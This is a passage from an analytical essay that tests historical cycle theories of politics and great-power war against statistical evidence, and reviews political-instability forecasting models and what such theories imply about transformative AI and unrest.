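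The son replaced these periods with a 30-year cycle of "public purpose and private interest". According to The New Republic's *What If the Political Pendulum Doesn’t Swing Back?*, he expected economic trouble to discredit Reagan's individualism by the end of the 1980s. Clinton's victory roughly fit this timing and surprised many experts. Mayer, despite his polling data, had expected more Republican presidents. But Clinton's presidency was a weak version of a liberal revival, since he soon had to work with a Republican Congress.

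The cycle has been less helpful since. Goertzel extended it to a liberal period from 1993 to 2010 and a conservative one from 2010 to 2026, but George W. Bush governed for eight years of the liberal period, and Democrats held the White House for most of the conservative one. The Schlesingers could reply that they were describing the national mood, which either party may have to follow. But Mayer's polls do not fit their dates well either. Opinion moved to the right from 1974 to 1980 and back to the left from 1981 to 1988, in the middle of a conservative period. It could have still been very conservative when it began moving left, but these swings lasted only seven or eight years, about half as long as the cycle requires.

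### Forecasts that influence events

A forecast can affect its own outcome if powerful people believe it. Steve Bannon based his film *Generation Zero* (2010) on Strauss and Howe's theory and later served as President Trump's chief strategist until August 2017. Tales of Times Forgotten warns that people who think a crisis is inevitable may do less to prevent one. If a crisis then came, the forecast would get a good Brier score even if generations played no part in causing it.

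There is little sign that the forecast has fulfilled itself on a large scale. The 2008 crash came before Bannon's film, and he had left the White House long before the pandemic. A forecast can also defeat itself. Strauss and Howe wanted readers to prepare for the crisis, and if enough people had done so, it might have been milder.

Belief in the Schlesingers' cycle may encourage passivity in the same way. The New Republic criticizes Democrats for waiting for the pendulum to swing back after Trump's reelection. The younger Schlesinger, by contrast, worked to bring about the change he forecast. In *The New Mood in Politics* (1960), he wrote that the "Eisenhower epoch" was "drawing to a natural end". The forecast was correct, and the next year he joined Kennedy's White House.

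## Cycles of great-power war

In Strauss and Howe's theory, war is one form a crisis can take, but other scholars have looked for cycles in the wars themselves. According to *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, a history of this research, the political scientist Quincy Wright noticed in 1942 that major wars since about 1700 had clustered roughly every fifty years, with every second cluster more severe. The two main later theories build on these patterns. George Modelski and William Thompson concentrate on the largest wars, which came about a century apart. Joshua Goldstein ties severe wars to economic waves of about fifty years.

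### A new leader each century

In Modelski's theory, one state at a time keeps order in the wider world, mainly through its navy and its control of long-distance trade. It wins this position in a "global war" lasting about a generation. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* gives his list of leaders and the wars from which they emerged: Portugal (1494–1517), the Netherlands (1579–1609), Britain (1688–1713 and again 1792–1815), and the United States (the two world wars, which he treats as one conflict).

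Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, explains the cycle's four phases by the demand for order and its supply. During a global war, every state wants order but none can provide it. After the war, the winner does. Britain had 66% of the world's warships in 1816 and went on to set the rules of trade, and the United States helped found the United Nations, the World Bank and NATO. After some decades, other states take security for granted and resent the leader. In the last phase, "deconcentration", the leader lacks the resources or the will to maintain order, and a challenger gathers allies. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, emphasize uneven economic growth, which first concentrates power in one state and later spreads it out.

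This is a plausible account of why leaders decline, but it does not explain why the process should take a century. Modelski at first matched each cycle to two Kondratiev waves. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* objects that he never explained why two rather than one or three, and notes that he later separated the two processes.

The best evidence for the cycle is its regularity. Modelski's global wars began 85, 109, 104 and 122 years apart, all within 20% of the average. Events occurring at random would be spaced that evenly only about one time in 250. But Modelski chose the wars, and his list omits the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Levy's *War in the modern great power system* (2014, first published in 1983), the standard source of data, puts the great powers' losses at about 2.1 million soldiers in that war and only 48,000 in the War of the Armada, the main great-power conflict it lists for Modelski's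 global war of 1579–1609. With the Thirty Years' War included, the gaps are 85, 39, 70, 104 and 122 years.

Modelski could reply that a global war is one that produces a new leading state, however many people it kills. That definition requires agreement on which state was leading, but some historians rank Spain above Portugal in the sixteenth century. *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, which defends the theory, concedes that its assumptions "are not widely accepted by scholars of world politics".

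### Severe wars and long economic waves

Goldstein set out his theory in *Long Cycles* (1988). When economies grow quickly, governments can afford larger armies and wars. The wars raise prices and weaken the economy, growth slows, and states need decades to recover before they can pay for another war as large.

In *Data Analysis 3*, Goldstein tested this by comparing the 64 wars on Levy's list that had great powers on both sides with economic upswings and downswings from 1495 to 1975. The number of wars hardly differed, with 31 mainly in upswings and 27 mainly in downswings, but up to 1892 about six times as many soldiers died per year in the upswing wars. He identified ten peaks, only some of which belong to Modelski's global wars.

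| Goldstein's peak | Years | Battle deaths per year | Modelski's global war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and Second Wars of Charles V | 1521–29 | 13,000 | None |
| Fifth War of Charles V | 1552–56 | 22,000 | None |
| War of the Armada | 1593–1604 | 11,000 | 1579–1609 |
| Thirty Years' War, last phase | 1635–48 | 88,000 | None |
| War of the Spanish Succession | 1701–13 | 107,000 | 1688–1713 |
| Seven Years' War | 1755–63 | 124,000 | None |
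| Napoleonic Wars | 1803–15 | 156,000 | 1792–1815 |
| Franco-Prussian War | 1870–71 | 90,000 | None |
| First World War | 1914–18 | 1,934,000 | 1914–45 |
| Second World War | 1939–45 | 2,158,000 | 1914–45 |

Goldstein also describes a slower cycle of about 150 years in which one country rises to dominance through a "hegemonic war". He counts three such wars, in 1618–48, 1793–1815 and 1914–45, so he and Modelski agree on only the last two.

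By Goldstein's figures, nine of the ten upswings had a higher death rate than the downswing before them. If upswings and downswings were equally deadly, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time.

However, the long waves are dated largely from prices. In Goldstein's own statistical test, war deaths since 1790 helped to predict later prices, but not the reverse. Prices would therefore tend to peak after a severe war even if economic growth had played no part in causing the war.

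The Second World War also fits the theory poorly. Goldstein took his twentieth-century dates from the economist Ernest Mandel, who gave the start of the last upswing as 1940 or 1948. Goldstein used 1940, but the later date would put the war in a downswing. Even on his dating, the war came at the start of an upswing, when it should have come near the end. He calls it an anomaly and says that one exception in ten is not bad, but adds that because it is the latest case, nobody can tell whether it is a single exception or the start of a new pattern.

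### Forecasts for the twenty-first century

In *The Past and the Future*, another chapter of his book, Goldstein expected production to pick up in the 1990s, probably led by computers and telecommunications, and the risk of war to rise some years later. This made 2000 to 2030 a "danger zone" for great-power war, with the highest risk in the 2020s. If American power declined slowly, the danger of a hegemonic war might instead come in the second half of the century. He wrote that he was "emphatically not making a prediction", because the cycles change over time and there are few past cases.

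Modelski (2005), in *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, gave more exact dates. He expected the world to spend 2000 to 2026 building coalitions and 2026 to 2050 in "macrodecision", the phase that had previously brought global war. He thought democracies might settle the leadership peacefully, and that the United States would probably win a second term as leader.

Other scholars made bolder forecasts. In *The Next World War*, Chase-Dunn and Podobnik (1995) saw a "significantly high probability" of war among the leading states in the 2020s. Tausch (2007), in *War Cycles*, reports that the pair later gave even odds of a global war by about 2020, with Japan or a German-led Europe as America's most likely opponent. The sociologist Terry Boswell expected a global war between 2010 and 2020. Tausch also quotes Goldstein as writing in 2005 that the decade of the 2020s "still worries me".

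| Forecaster | Forecast | Window | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein, 1988 | Raised danger of great-power war, highest in the 2020s | 2000–2030 | Open |
| Goldstein, 1988 | Later hegemonic war if American decline is slow | 2050–2100 | Not yet begun |
| Chase-Dunn and Podobnik, 1995 | High probability of war among leading states | 2020s | Open until the end of 2029 |
| Chase-Dunn and Podobnik, 1999 | Global war (50%) | By about 2020 | No war: Brier score 0.25 |
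| Boswell, 1999 | Global war | 2010–2020 | Miss |
| Modelski, 2005 | Contest for world leadership, perhaps without war | 2026–2050 | Just opened |

The open forecasts would be hard to score even if war came. The great-power wars on Levy's list since 1815 fall into three clusters: 1853–71, 1914–21 and 1939–53. That is one every 45 years over the 135 years to 1950. At that rate, a window as long as Goldstein's would contain a new outbreak about half the time, and one as long as Modelski's about 43% of the time. Neither forecaster gave a probability. Modelski's forecast also allows for both war and peace, so its most testable claim is that the United States will still be the leading power in 2050.

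In the 1990s, Modelski predicted that a community of democracies would become the focus of coalition-building by 2000. More than 100 countries did meet in Warsaw that year to found a "Community of Democracies", but in 2005 he conceded that it was not yet the focus of international organization.

Mandle uses Modelski's theory to compare the United States and China today with Britain and Germany before 1914. China is gaining faster than Germany did on every measure he uses. The United States is declining on more measures than Britain was, but it has a larger lead over its rival. His projections make it doubtful that China will come close to parity in the coming decades. He considers a global war possible, but treats the theory as a way of interpreting the past and does not claim it can predict one.

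### Why a random war is never due

By contrast, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the outbreaks of wars between 1820 and 1945 looked like a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate.

Wars in such a process have a constant hazard, as Ciliberti found for empires, so a long peace does not make war more likely. If the chance of war is one in six each year, it is still one in six after twenty peaceful years. In Modelski's theory, by contrast, the risk of global war is low just after the last one and much higher eighty years later.

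Random events also bunch together more than most people expect. In a Poisson process, 63% of the gaps are shorter than the average gap, and 5% are more than three times as long. Several wars in quick succession followed by a long peace can easily look like a cycle.

Later researchers mostly agreed with Richardson. *The War/Hegemony Debate 1* describes a study by David Singer and Thomas Cusack of wars between 1816 and 1965, in which the time since a country's last war had little effect on its chance of fighting another. A few others reported cycles, but of very different lengths, including 25 and 200 years.

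Levy also concluded that periods of war and peace appeared "to be scattered at random". But as Goldstein points out, Levy judged this by looking at his data and ran no statistical test for cycles. Levy did find that a new war was most likely while another was under way, so outbreaks are not completely independent. He found no evidence that a war makes countries reluctant to fight the next one. This counts against one of Wright's explanations for the fifty-year pattern, that men who have fought teach their sons to dislike war, while their grandsons learn to find it romantic.

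In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) repeated Richardson's analysis with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a Poisson process, but only narrowly. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.13, and researchers who use this method usually reject a model at 0.1 or below.

The pattern is different for repeated conflicts between the same two countries. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps between such conflicts, including threats and shows of force as well as wars. More of the gaps were short or very long than a Poisson process with a single rate would produce. The risk of a new conflict is highest soon after the last one and falls as peace continues, whereas a regular cycle of war would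 make it rise. Part of this pattern may come from combining hostile pairs of countries with friendly ones. Even if each pair had its own constant risk, the hostile pairs would supply most of the short gaps and the friendly pairs most of the long ones.

### The long peace since 1945

If the risk of war is constant, the relative peace since 1945 could also be luck. Richardson wrote that variations in the number of deaths "might be merely random", according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019). Clauset tested this idea in a 2018 paper and repeats the results in his 2019 chapter.

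Wars vary enormously in size. Among the larger wars in Clauset's data, the number above a given death toll is only about 3.4 times the number above ten times that toll. A few giant wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long periods without such a war are normal.

Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold met by a quarter of the 95 wars he studied. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. He then kept the dates of all 95 wars but repeatedly assigned their sizes at random. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Even a period like 1914–39, with its ten large wars, appeared in 11% of them.

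The 62% is the chance of finding such a peace anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had chosen the postwar period in advance would expect about 8.5 large wars at the average rate, with about a 15% chance of five or fewer. The 15% may be the fairer figure, because 1945 was an obvious turning point, with the first nuclear weapons and a new international order. Even so, it is far from proof that the underlying rate of large wars has fallen.

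If the risk of large wars is constant, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. But he cannot rule out a modest improvement since 1945. If large wars continued at their postwar rate, the peace would not be statistically distinguishable from luck until about 2100. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* cites a study by Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel that found a change in the size of large wars after 1945 or 1950, but only for some definitions of a large war.

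### Too few great-power wars

Clauset's result is only weak evidence about wars between great powers, because his data include every interstate war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Nine of the great-power wars on Levy's list began between 1816 and 1950, an average of one every 15 years, and none has begun since. The chance of such a 76-year gap depends on whether the wars were independent events. If they were, and their rate was constant, the chance would be about 0.6%, which would be strong evidence that something had changed. But Levy also found that wars spread, and if the nine wars were three outbreaks, the chance rises to 18% and the long peace could easily be luck.

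The same shortage of cases makes it hard to rule out a cycle. Clauset's data start in 1823, after Modelski's fourth global war, and contain only the fifth, so they can't show whether global wars come a century apart. Goldstein's theory is also compatible with random timing for wars in general, because it is about how deadly wars are, not how often they start.

Goldstein's results on war deaths depended heavily on the length of the record. In the data since 1815, he found no fifty-year cycle, only a weak 26-year one that came entirely from the gap between the two world wars. In all the data since 1495, he found a cycle of 50 to 60 years, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Those five centuries contain about ten such cycles, and the earliest peaks are faint.

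Silverberg's *When is a Wave a Wave?* (2005) found no scientific consensus that economic or political history favors cycles of any particular length. According to Tausch, Silverberg had tested both Levy's figures for war deaths and Modelski and Thompson's index of sea power. New evidence on Modelski's cycle will accumulate very slowly. A global war that began between 2026 and 2050 would add only one gap between global wars to his existing four. That gap would be 112 to 136 years, probably the longest of the five.

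## How well statistical models and human forecasters predict instability

Civil wars and collapses of government are far more common than wars between great powers, so researchers can test forecasts of them against many more cases. The best-known forecasting model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Its lead author was Jack Goldstone, whose work on revolutions was the starting point for structural-demographic theory.

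### Four variables and a two-year lead

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", such as a collapse of central authority or a fall of six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy. They counted 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a rate of 1.9% a year. The episodes include France in 1958 and Northern Ireland from 1971. Mass protests alone do not count, so the standard is much stricter than the one Turchin and Korotayev used to assess Turchin's 2010 forecast.

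Because outbreaks of instability are rare, the researchers used the case-control method from medicine, in which doctors compare each patient with several similar people who stayed healthy. For each of the 117 outbreaks with usable data, they randomly picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared all four as they had been two years before the outbreak. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with those of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. Without matching by region, the model might have reflected little more than the fact that Africa had more civil wars than Europe.

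They tested a large number of variables and kept four.

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Conflict nearby | Armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality | 75th percentile of countries, against 25th | 6.6 times higher |
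| Discrimination by the state | Severe discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 times higher |

A partial democracy with factionalism, such as Venezuela in the early 2000s, holds competitive elections for its leader, but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders consider low-level violence when they identify factionalism, so the model may partly be using existing violence to predict more violence. Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of factionalism did not change.

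The model correctly classified about 82% of both the outbreaks of instability and the stable cases. It did better on regime changes (about 88%) than on civil wars (about 80%). When it used data from four years beforehand instead of two, accuracy fell to 75%.

These results fit poorly with structural-demographic theory. Urbanization, public debt, inequality and demographic measures did not improve the forecasts, although the Political Stress Index includes urbanization, debt and the share of young adults. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions or demography do. Turchin could fairly reply that factionalism is a conflict within the elite. If debt and a surplus of elites make politics more factional, the variable for factionalism would already reflect their effects. In that case, though, measuring these slower pressures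 adds little to a forecast that already includes factionalism.

### Why an accurate model gives so many false alarms

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well the model would have predicted instability between 1995 and 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked the eligible countries by risk and flagged the top fifth.

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
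| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 outbreaks (86%) and correctly classified 81% of the stable cases. But stable cases were so common that the other 19% produced 233 false alarms, and only 18 of the 251 warnings (7%) were correct. By comparison, the credit-boom warning of a financial crisis was right about 40% of the time, though over three years rather than one.

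A 7% risk is more than four times the base rate of 1.7%, which could be very useful to an aid agency deciding where to send staff, but it is a poor reason to announce that a country is about to collapse. Overall accuracy is also misleading here. The model classified 81% of all cases correctly, but always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time and missed every crisis.

Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis case has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50%, and Schularick and Taylor's credit model scored about 70%. The table contains 21 × 1,225 = 25,725 pairs of one crisis case and one quiet case. In 69% of them only the crisis case had a warning, in 3% only the quiet case did, and in 28% both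 or neither did. The AUROC for the table is therefore 69% plus half of 28%, or about 83%. The full ranking would give a slightly different figure because it breaks the ties.

The AUROC does not depend on how rare crises are. If crises were ten times rarer and the model ranked countries equally well, its AUROC would stay at 83%, but fewer than 1% of its warnings would come true.

The model performs less well on the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew the right probabilities for the two groups, 7.2% for countries with a warning and 0.3% for the rest, would have averaged 0.0158, compared with 0.0166 for giving the base rate every time. That is a skill score of only about 5%, even though the model ranks countries well.

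Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, prefer a measure that combines the share of warnings that come true with the share of crises caught. Their model, which uses only the type of government, infant mortality and years since the last instability, scored 0.108 for forecasts one year ahead, while random guessing would score about 0.02. The model of armed conflict in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) had an AUROC of 93% over 36 months but an average precision of only 27%, which means that many of its high-risk forecasts were false alarms.

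### The model's decline

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the Task Force model on other periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards.

The Arab uprisings broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as the safest type of government, but Bowlsby and colleagues found that these events did not fully account for the decline. They found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and another of armed conflict. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and that a successful forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

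The original test may also have overstated the model's accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues estimated the weights for each year from earlier data, but they chose the four variables using data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 outbreaks fell outside that data, and the model predicted three of them. Luck may also have helped, since a model that catches 75% of outbreaks in the long run would catch at least 18 of 21 about 19% of the time. Baillie and colleagues suspect that several older models overfitted their data. Accuracy declined in three different models, which makes a real change in the causes of instability plausible, but overstated early results probably explain some of the decline.

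According to Baillie and colleagues, forecasters can no longer run the original model because nobody has updated its measure of state-led discrimination since 2009.

### Forecasting deaths in war

Newer systems forecast how many people will die in armed conflict and where. One of the most prominent is VIEWS, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, which uses data on past violence, the economy, climate and politics to make monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Wars often last for years, so a list of the previous year's deadliest countries would probably do well too.

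The number of deaths is harder to predict. For 2026, VIEWS projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half of the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time PRIO published the forecast. The model allows for the possibility of the war ending, and PRIO says its forecasts tend to be conservative.

In 2023 PRIO invited other researchers to compete at forecasting conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to submit their forecasts in advance and give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. In February 2025, PRIO reported that a simple benchmark named Conflictology was leading at both the national and the local level. Conflictology uses the death counts from 12 recent months as the range of possible outcomes for each future month.

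Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) eventually ranked first among the contributions at the local level. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares and forecasts deaths in each. In tests on 2018 to 2023, its main model's average error was 1% to 12% lower than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. The gain is small partly because fewer than 0.4% of the monthly figures are above zero, and a simulation suggested that this gain reflects a sizable improvement in places with fighting. But the model's average error rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2021, so changes in the violence affected the error far more than the choice of model did.

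Mittermaier and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that their forecasts predicted where people would die better than when. Wealth, geography and political institutions change too slowly to help much in predicting timing. Recent violence changes faster and is usually the most useful predictor. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only data on past conflict, with no political or economic data, and still beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on its main measure for all three types of violence.

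Relying on the past makes forecasts less accurate when violence spreads or subsides. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, where the VIEWS forecast closely resembled the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The example comes from researchers promoting a rival model, so it may not be typical.

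### Experts and long horizons

Human forecasters do not have a clear advantage over these models. According to slides from Parus Analytics, a political forecasting consultancy, "superforecasters" (the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) are about as accurate as the Task Force model. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell toward chance for events about five years ahead.

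Some subjects remain predictable for much longer. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders changed within 5, 10 or 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

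*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same forecasts, gives an AUROC of 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists on nuclear weapons over 25 years. The specialists' lead grew as the horizon lengthened. On borders, the easiest task was a five-year forecast, which had an AUROC of 86%. The article suggests that the scores were high because the questions were fairly easy, the forecasters were unusually good, or both.

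This is probably the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, but it gives limited support to cycle theories. Many of the comparisons were easy, since almost anyone in 1988 would have thought Pakistan more likely than Portugal to build a nuclear weapon. Cycle theorists also usually claim to predict when a country will have a crisis, which is a different task from ranking countries by risk.

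Social scientists have done worse on faster-moving subjects, even over a single year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, reports two forecasting tournaments, with 86 teams of researchers in the first and 120 in the second. The teams received past data on subjects such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts for the next year. On average they were no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the historical average would return or that a linear trend would continue. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

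### Forecasts of civil war in the United States

The Task Force model's forecast for the United States depends mostly on how coders classify the government. Goldstone and colleagues counted all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as full democracies. If the United States became a partial democracy with factionalism and nothing else changed, its odds of instability would rise about 14-fold.

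The political scientist Barbara Walter, who had served on the Task Force, made a similar argument in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022). Polity, the project that supplies the democracy scores, had lowered the American score in 2020 to just below its threshold for a democracy. Walter put the risk of civil war in partly democratic countries with strong factions at just under 4% a year. If the United States stayed in that category for ten years, its total risk would be about a third, close to Dalio's 30%.

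Her estimate has a clearer basis than Dalio's because it starts from a group of comparable countries, though few of them were as rich as the United States or had been democracies for as long. But Polity raised the score again the following year, and a forecast that depends this much on a few coders' judgment is fragile. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Task Force model's performance has declined, which is another reason for caution because type of government was the model's strongest predictor.

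### What a forecast decades ahead has to beat

A short-range model can also give useful odds for a whole decade without assuming a cycle. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk became unstable within five years and nearly 70% within ten. In their 1995–2004 test, about 11% of countries in the top tenth became unstable each year. If that risk is constant, it compounds to 45% over five years and 69% over ten, almost exactly their estimates. To improve on this, a theorist with a longer horizon would have to identify the dangerous countries earlier or say more precisely when the danger will peak.

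Turchin relies on wages, debts and elite numbers, which change slowly. In the conflict models, slow variables like these have been poor guides to timing. He can reasonably use them to claim that the risk of instability is high over a decade or two, but forecasting a peak in a particular year is probably harder and requires much more evidence.

Some inputs to a long-range forecast are fairly predictable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But a forecaster also has to know how population, wages or debt will affect politics decades later. If these effects can change within ten years, as Bowlsby and colleagues believe, a formula that fitted Qing China or nineteenth-century America may not work in the 2030s.

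Researchers could test this by adding the Political Stress Index to a model like the Task Force's and checking whether it ranks countries better. They would need many more than the twelve countries for which Turchin plans to publish forecasts, because at the base rate of 1.7% a year, twelve countries would have only about two outbreaks of instability in ten years. Counting riots and demonstrations would provide more events, but much milder ones.

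## What the theories imply about transformative AI and unrest

Transformative AI would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could affect most of the quantities that cycle theorists track, including wages, debt and the demand for educated people. Turchin expects AI to make unrest worse, while Perez thinks a golden age could follow the next crash.

### Surplus lawyers

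In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin compares workers with horses. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million. No revolt followed, because horses have no social power. American men without college degrees fared better than the horses but also had little power. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s. Turchin argues that without leaders from the elite, they could do little more than vote for populists such as Trump.

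AI also threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organize. Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About half of law graduates start on salaries near $60,000 and a quarter near $190,000, and many owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He expects a "huge destabilizing shock" over roughly a decade, and writes that societies with so many frustrated graduates have usually ended up in revolution or civil war.

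Automating 44% of legal work doesn't necessarily remove 44% of the jobs, since cheaper legal services may attract more clients. Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin, Castro, Lincoln and Gandhi were all lawyers, but lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, and Lincoln had a prosperous practice. A fair test would measure how often a surplus of lawyers leads to revolution across all the countries that had one, including those with no revolution. In Georgescu's figures, law school enrollment fell after 2009 and graduates' incomes recovered, so a surplus can also shrink peacefully within ten years.

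Turchin's theory also requires a discontented public for the disappointed graduates to lead. Small Wars Journal (2025), which applies his theory to AI, suggests that workers who were hurt by earlier waves of automation may feel that the educated are getting what they deserve. Balcazar, in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, does not expect workers to unite, because AI helps some and harms others. If both are right, AI could create many potential leaders with few followers.

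Surplus graduates may also turn to ordinary politics. *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, an archive page on Turchin's website, includes a November 2025 essay that credits Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York largely to young graduates who earn barely enough to live on. The election of a socialist mayor is consistent with elite overproduction, but it is a much milder outcome than a civil war.

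Peter Turchin has continued to write about AI. His website lists "China and AGI", a November 2026 report on his trip to Chongqing. His formal forecasts are harder to connect to AI. The abstract of his and Orlandi's forecast for Japan to 2050 lists the usual three pressures but doesn't mention AI.

### Owners and earners

Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, divide the elite by source of income and describe a class of Americans who are in the top tenth by income from work, income from capital and total income. This class makes up about 3% of the population, and its share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico the figure is below 1%. If income from work and capital were unrelated, about 1% of people (a tenth of a tenth) would be in the top tenth for both, so the American overlap is about three times what chance would produce.

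Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to test this class by changing the relationship between capital and labor. A senior lawyer with a large portfolio of stocks could lose much of her salary to AI and still gain overall as profits rise. A new graduate who has only a salary would have no investment gains to offset the loss. AI could therefore set older, wealthier members of the elite against younger people trying to join it, which is close to what Turchin fears.

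Their essay also recalls an earlier forecast, the political theorist James Burnham's 1941 claim that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. Managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. Someone who foresaw the growing importance of managers could still have been completely wrong about the politics that followed.

### Golden ages, debts and generations

Perez's theory leads to opposite forecasts depending on whether AI is a late stage of the computer revolution or the start of a sixth revolution. The headline on her website about a crash before "the golden age of AI" implies that it is a late stage, in which case broad prosperity should follow the crash if governments respond well. But if AI is the start of a sixth revolution, the world is entering another installation period of two or three decades, with rising inequality and speculation, and the golden age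 will not begin until around the middle of the century. Either classification is defensible, since AI depends on the existing internet but also needs enormous new investment in chips, data centers and power. Unless Perez or her followers commit to one, they can fit almost any outcome to the theory.

Dalio counts new technology as one of the five forces in his Big Cycle. AI could affect his forecasts most directly by changing how fast government debt grows relative to the economy. With the American figures in his 2025 book, the ratio of federal debt to GDP, already about 100%, rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year. If AI raised economic growth by 1.6 points, the ratio would stop rising. But interest rates might rise too, because companies would borrow heavily to invest in AI, and an equal rise in the rate on government debt would cancel the benefit. The government could also lose revenue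 if income moved from wages to profits, which it taxes more lightly. AI may therefore delay the debt crisis Dalio expects or bring it closer.

Howe's theory gives AI the smallest role, because it depends on the ages of the generations. It would put a climax in the early 2030s with or without new technology. If AI causes serious unrest in those years, followers of Howe and Turchin will both be able to count it as a success for their theory.

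### Automation in the Political Stress Index

Turchin's index at least allows a calculation. Suppose AI doubles GDP per person while wages and public debt stay the same in dollars, and everything else, including the size of the elite, is unchanged. As in the earlier example, half the population works and the relative wage starts at 1.0. Debt starts at 100% of GDP. The doubling of GDP per person cuts the relative wage to 0.5.

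| Component | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential (1/*w*) | 1.00 | 2.00 | Doubles |
| Elite mobilization potential (1/(1 − *λw*)) | 2.00 | 1.33 | Falls by a third |
| State fiscal distress (debt ÷ GDP) | 1.00 | 0.50 | Halves |
| PSI | 2.00 | 1.33 | Falls by a third |

By this calculation, a country becomes more stable when its economy doubles and its workers gain nothing. The main reason is that the formula assigns to the elite all income that workers do not earn. The elite's share of GDP rises from 50% to 75%, so its average member's income triples in dollars, and a richer elite has less reason to fight. Stability also rises because the government's debt shrinks relative to the economy.

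The index depends on the square of elite numbers, so it returns to its old level if the elite grows by 22%. How soon that happens depends on *μ*₀, which sets how fast people move into the elite when wages are low. At a relative wage of 0.5, the elite's share of the population grows by *μ*₀ a year, which is 0.2 percentage points at Turchin's nineteenth-century value of 0.002. At that rate, an elite that starts at 1% of the population would grow by 22% in about 13 months, but one that starts at 10% would take 11 years.

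Nobody has measured *μ*₀ for an economy that runs on AI, and it could be close to zero. In Turchin's model, low wages enrich many employers, some of whom rise into the elite. The profits from AI may go instead to a few companies that own the best models and the computers to run them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe case in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. This kind of concentration would keep elite numbers down, so the index would forecast little unrest.

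The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change to the example | PSI (starting level = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Wages double along with GDP | 0.50 |
| Debt doubles along with GDP | 1.33 |
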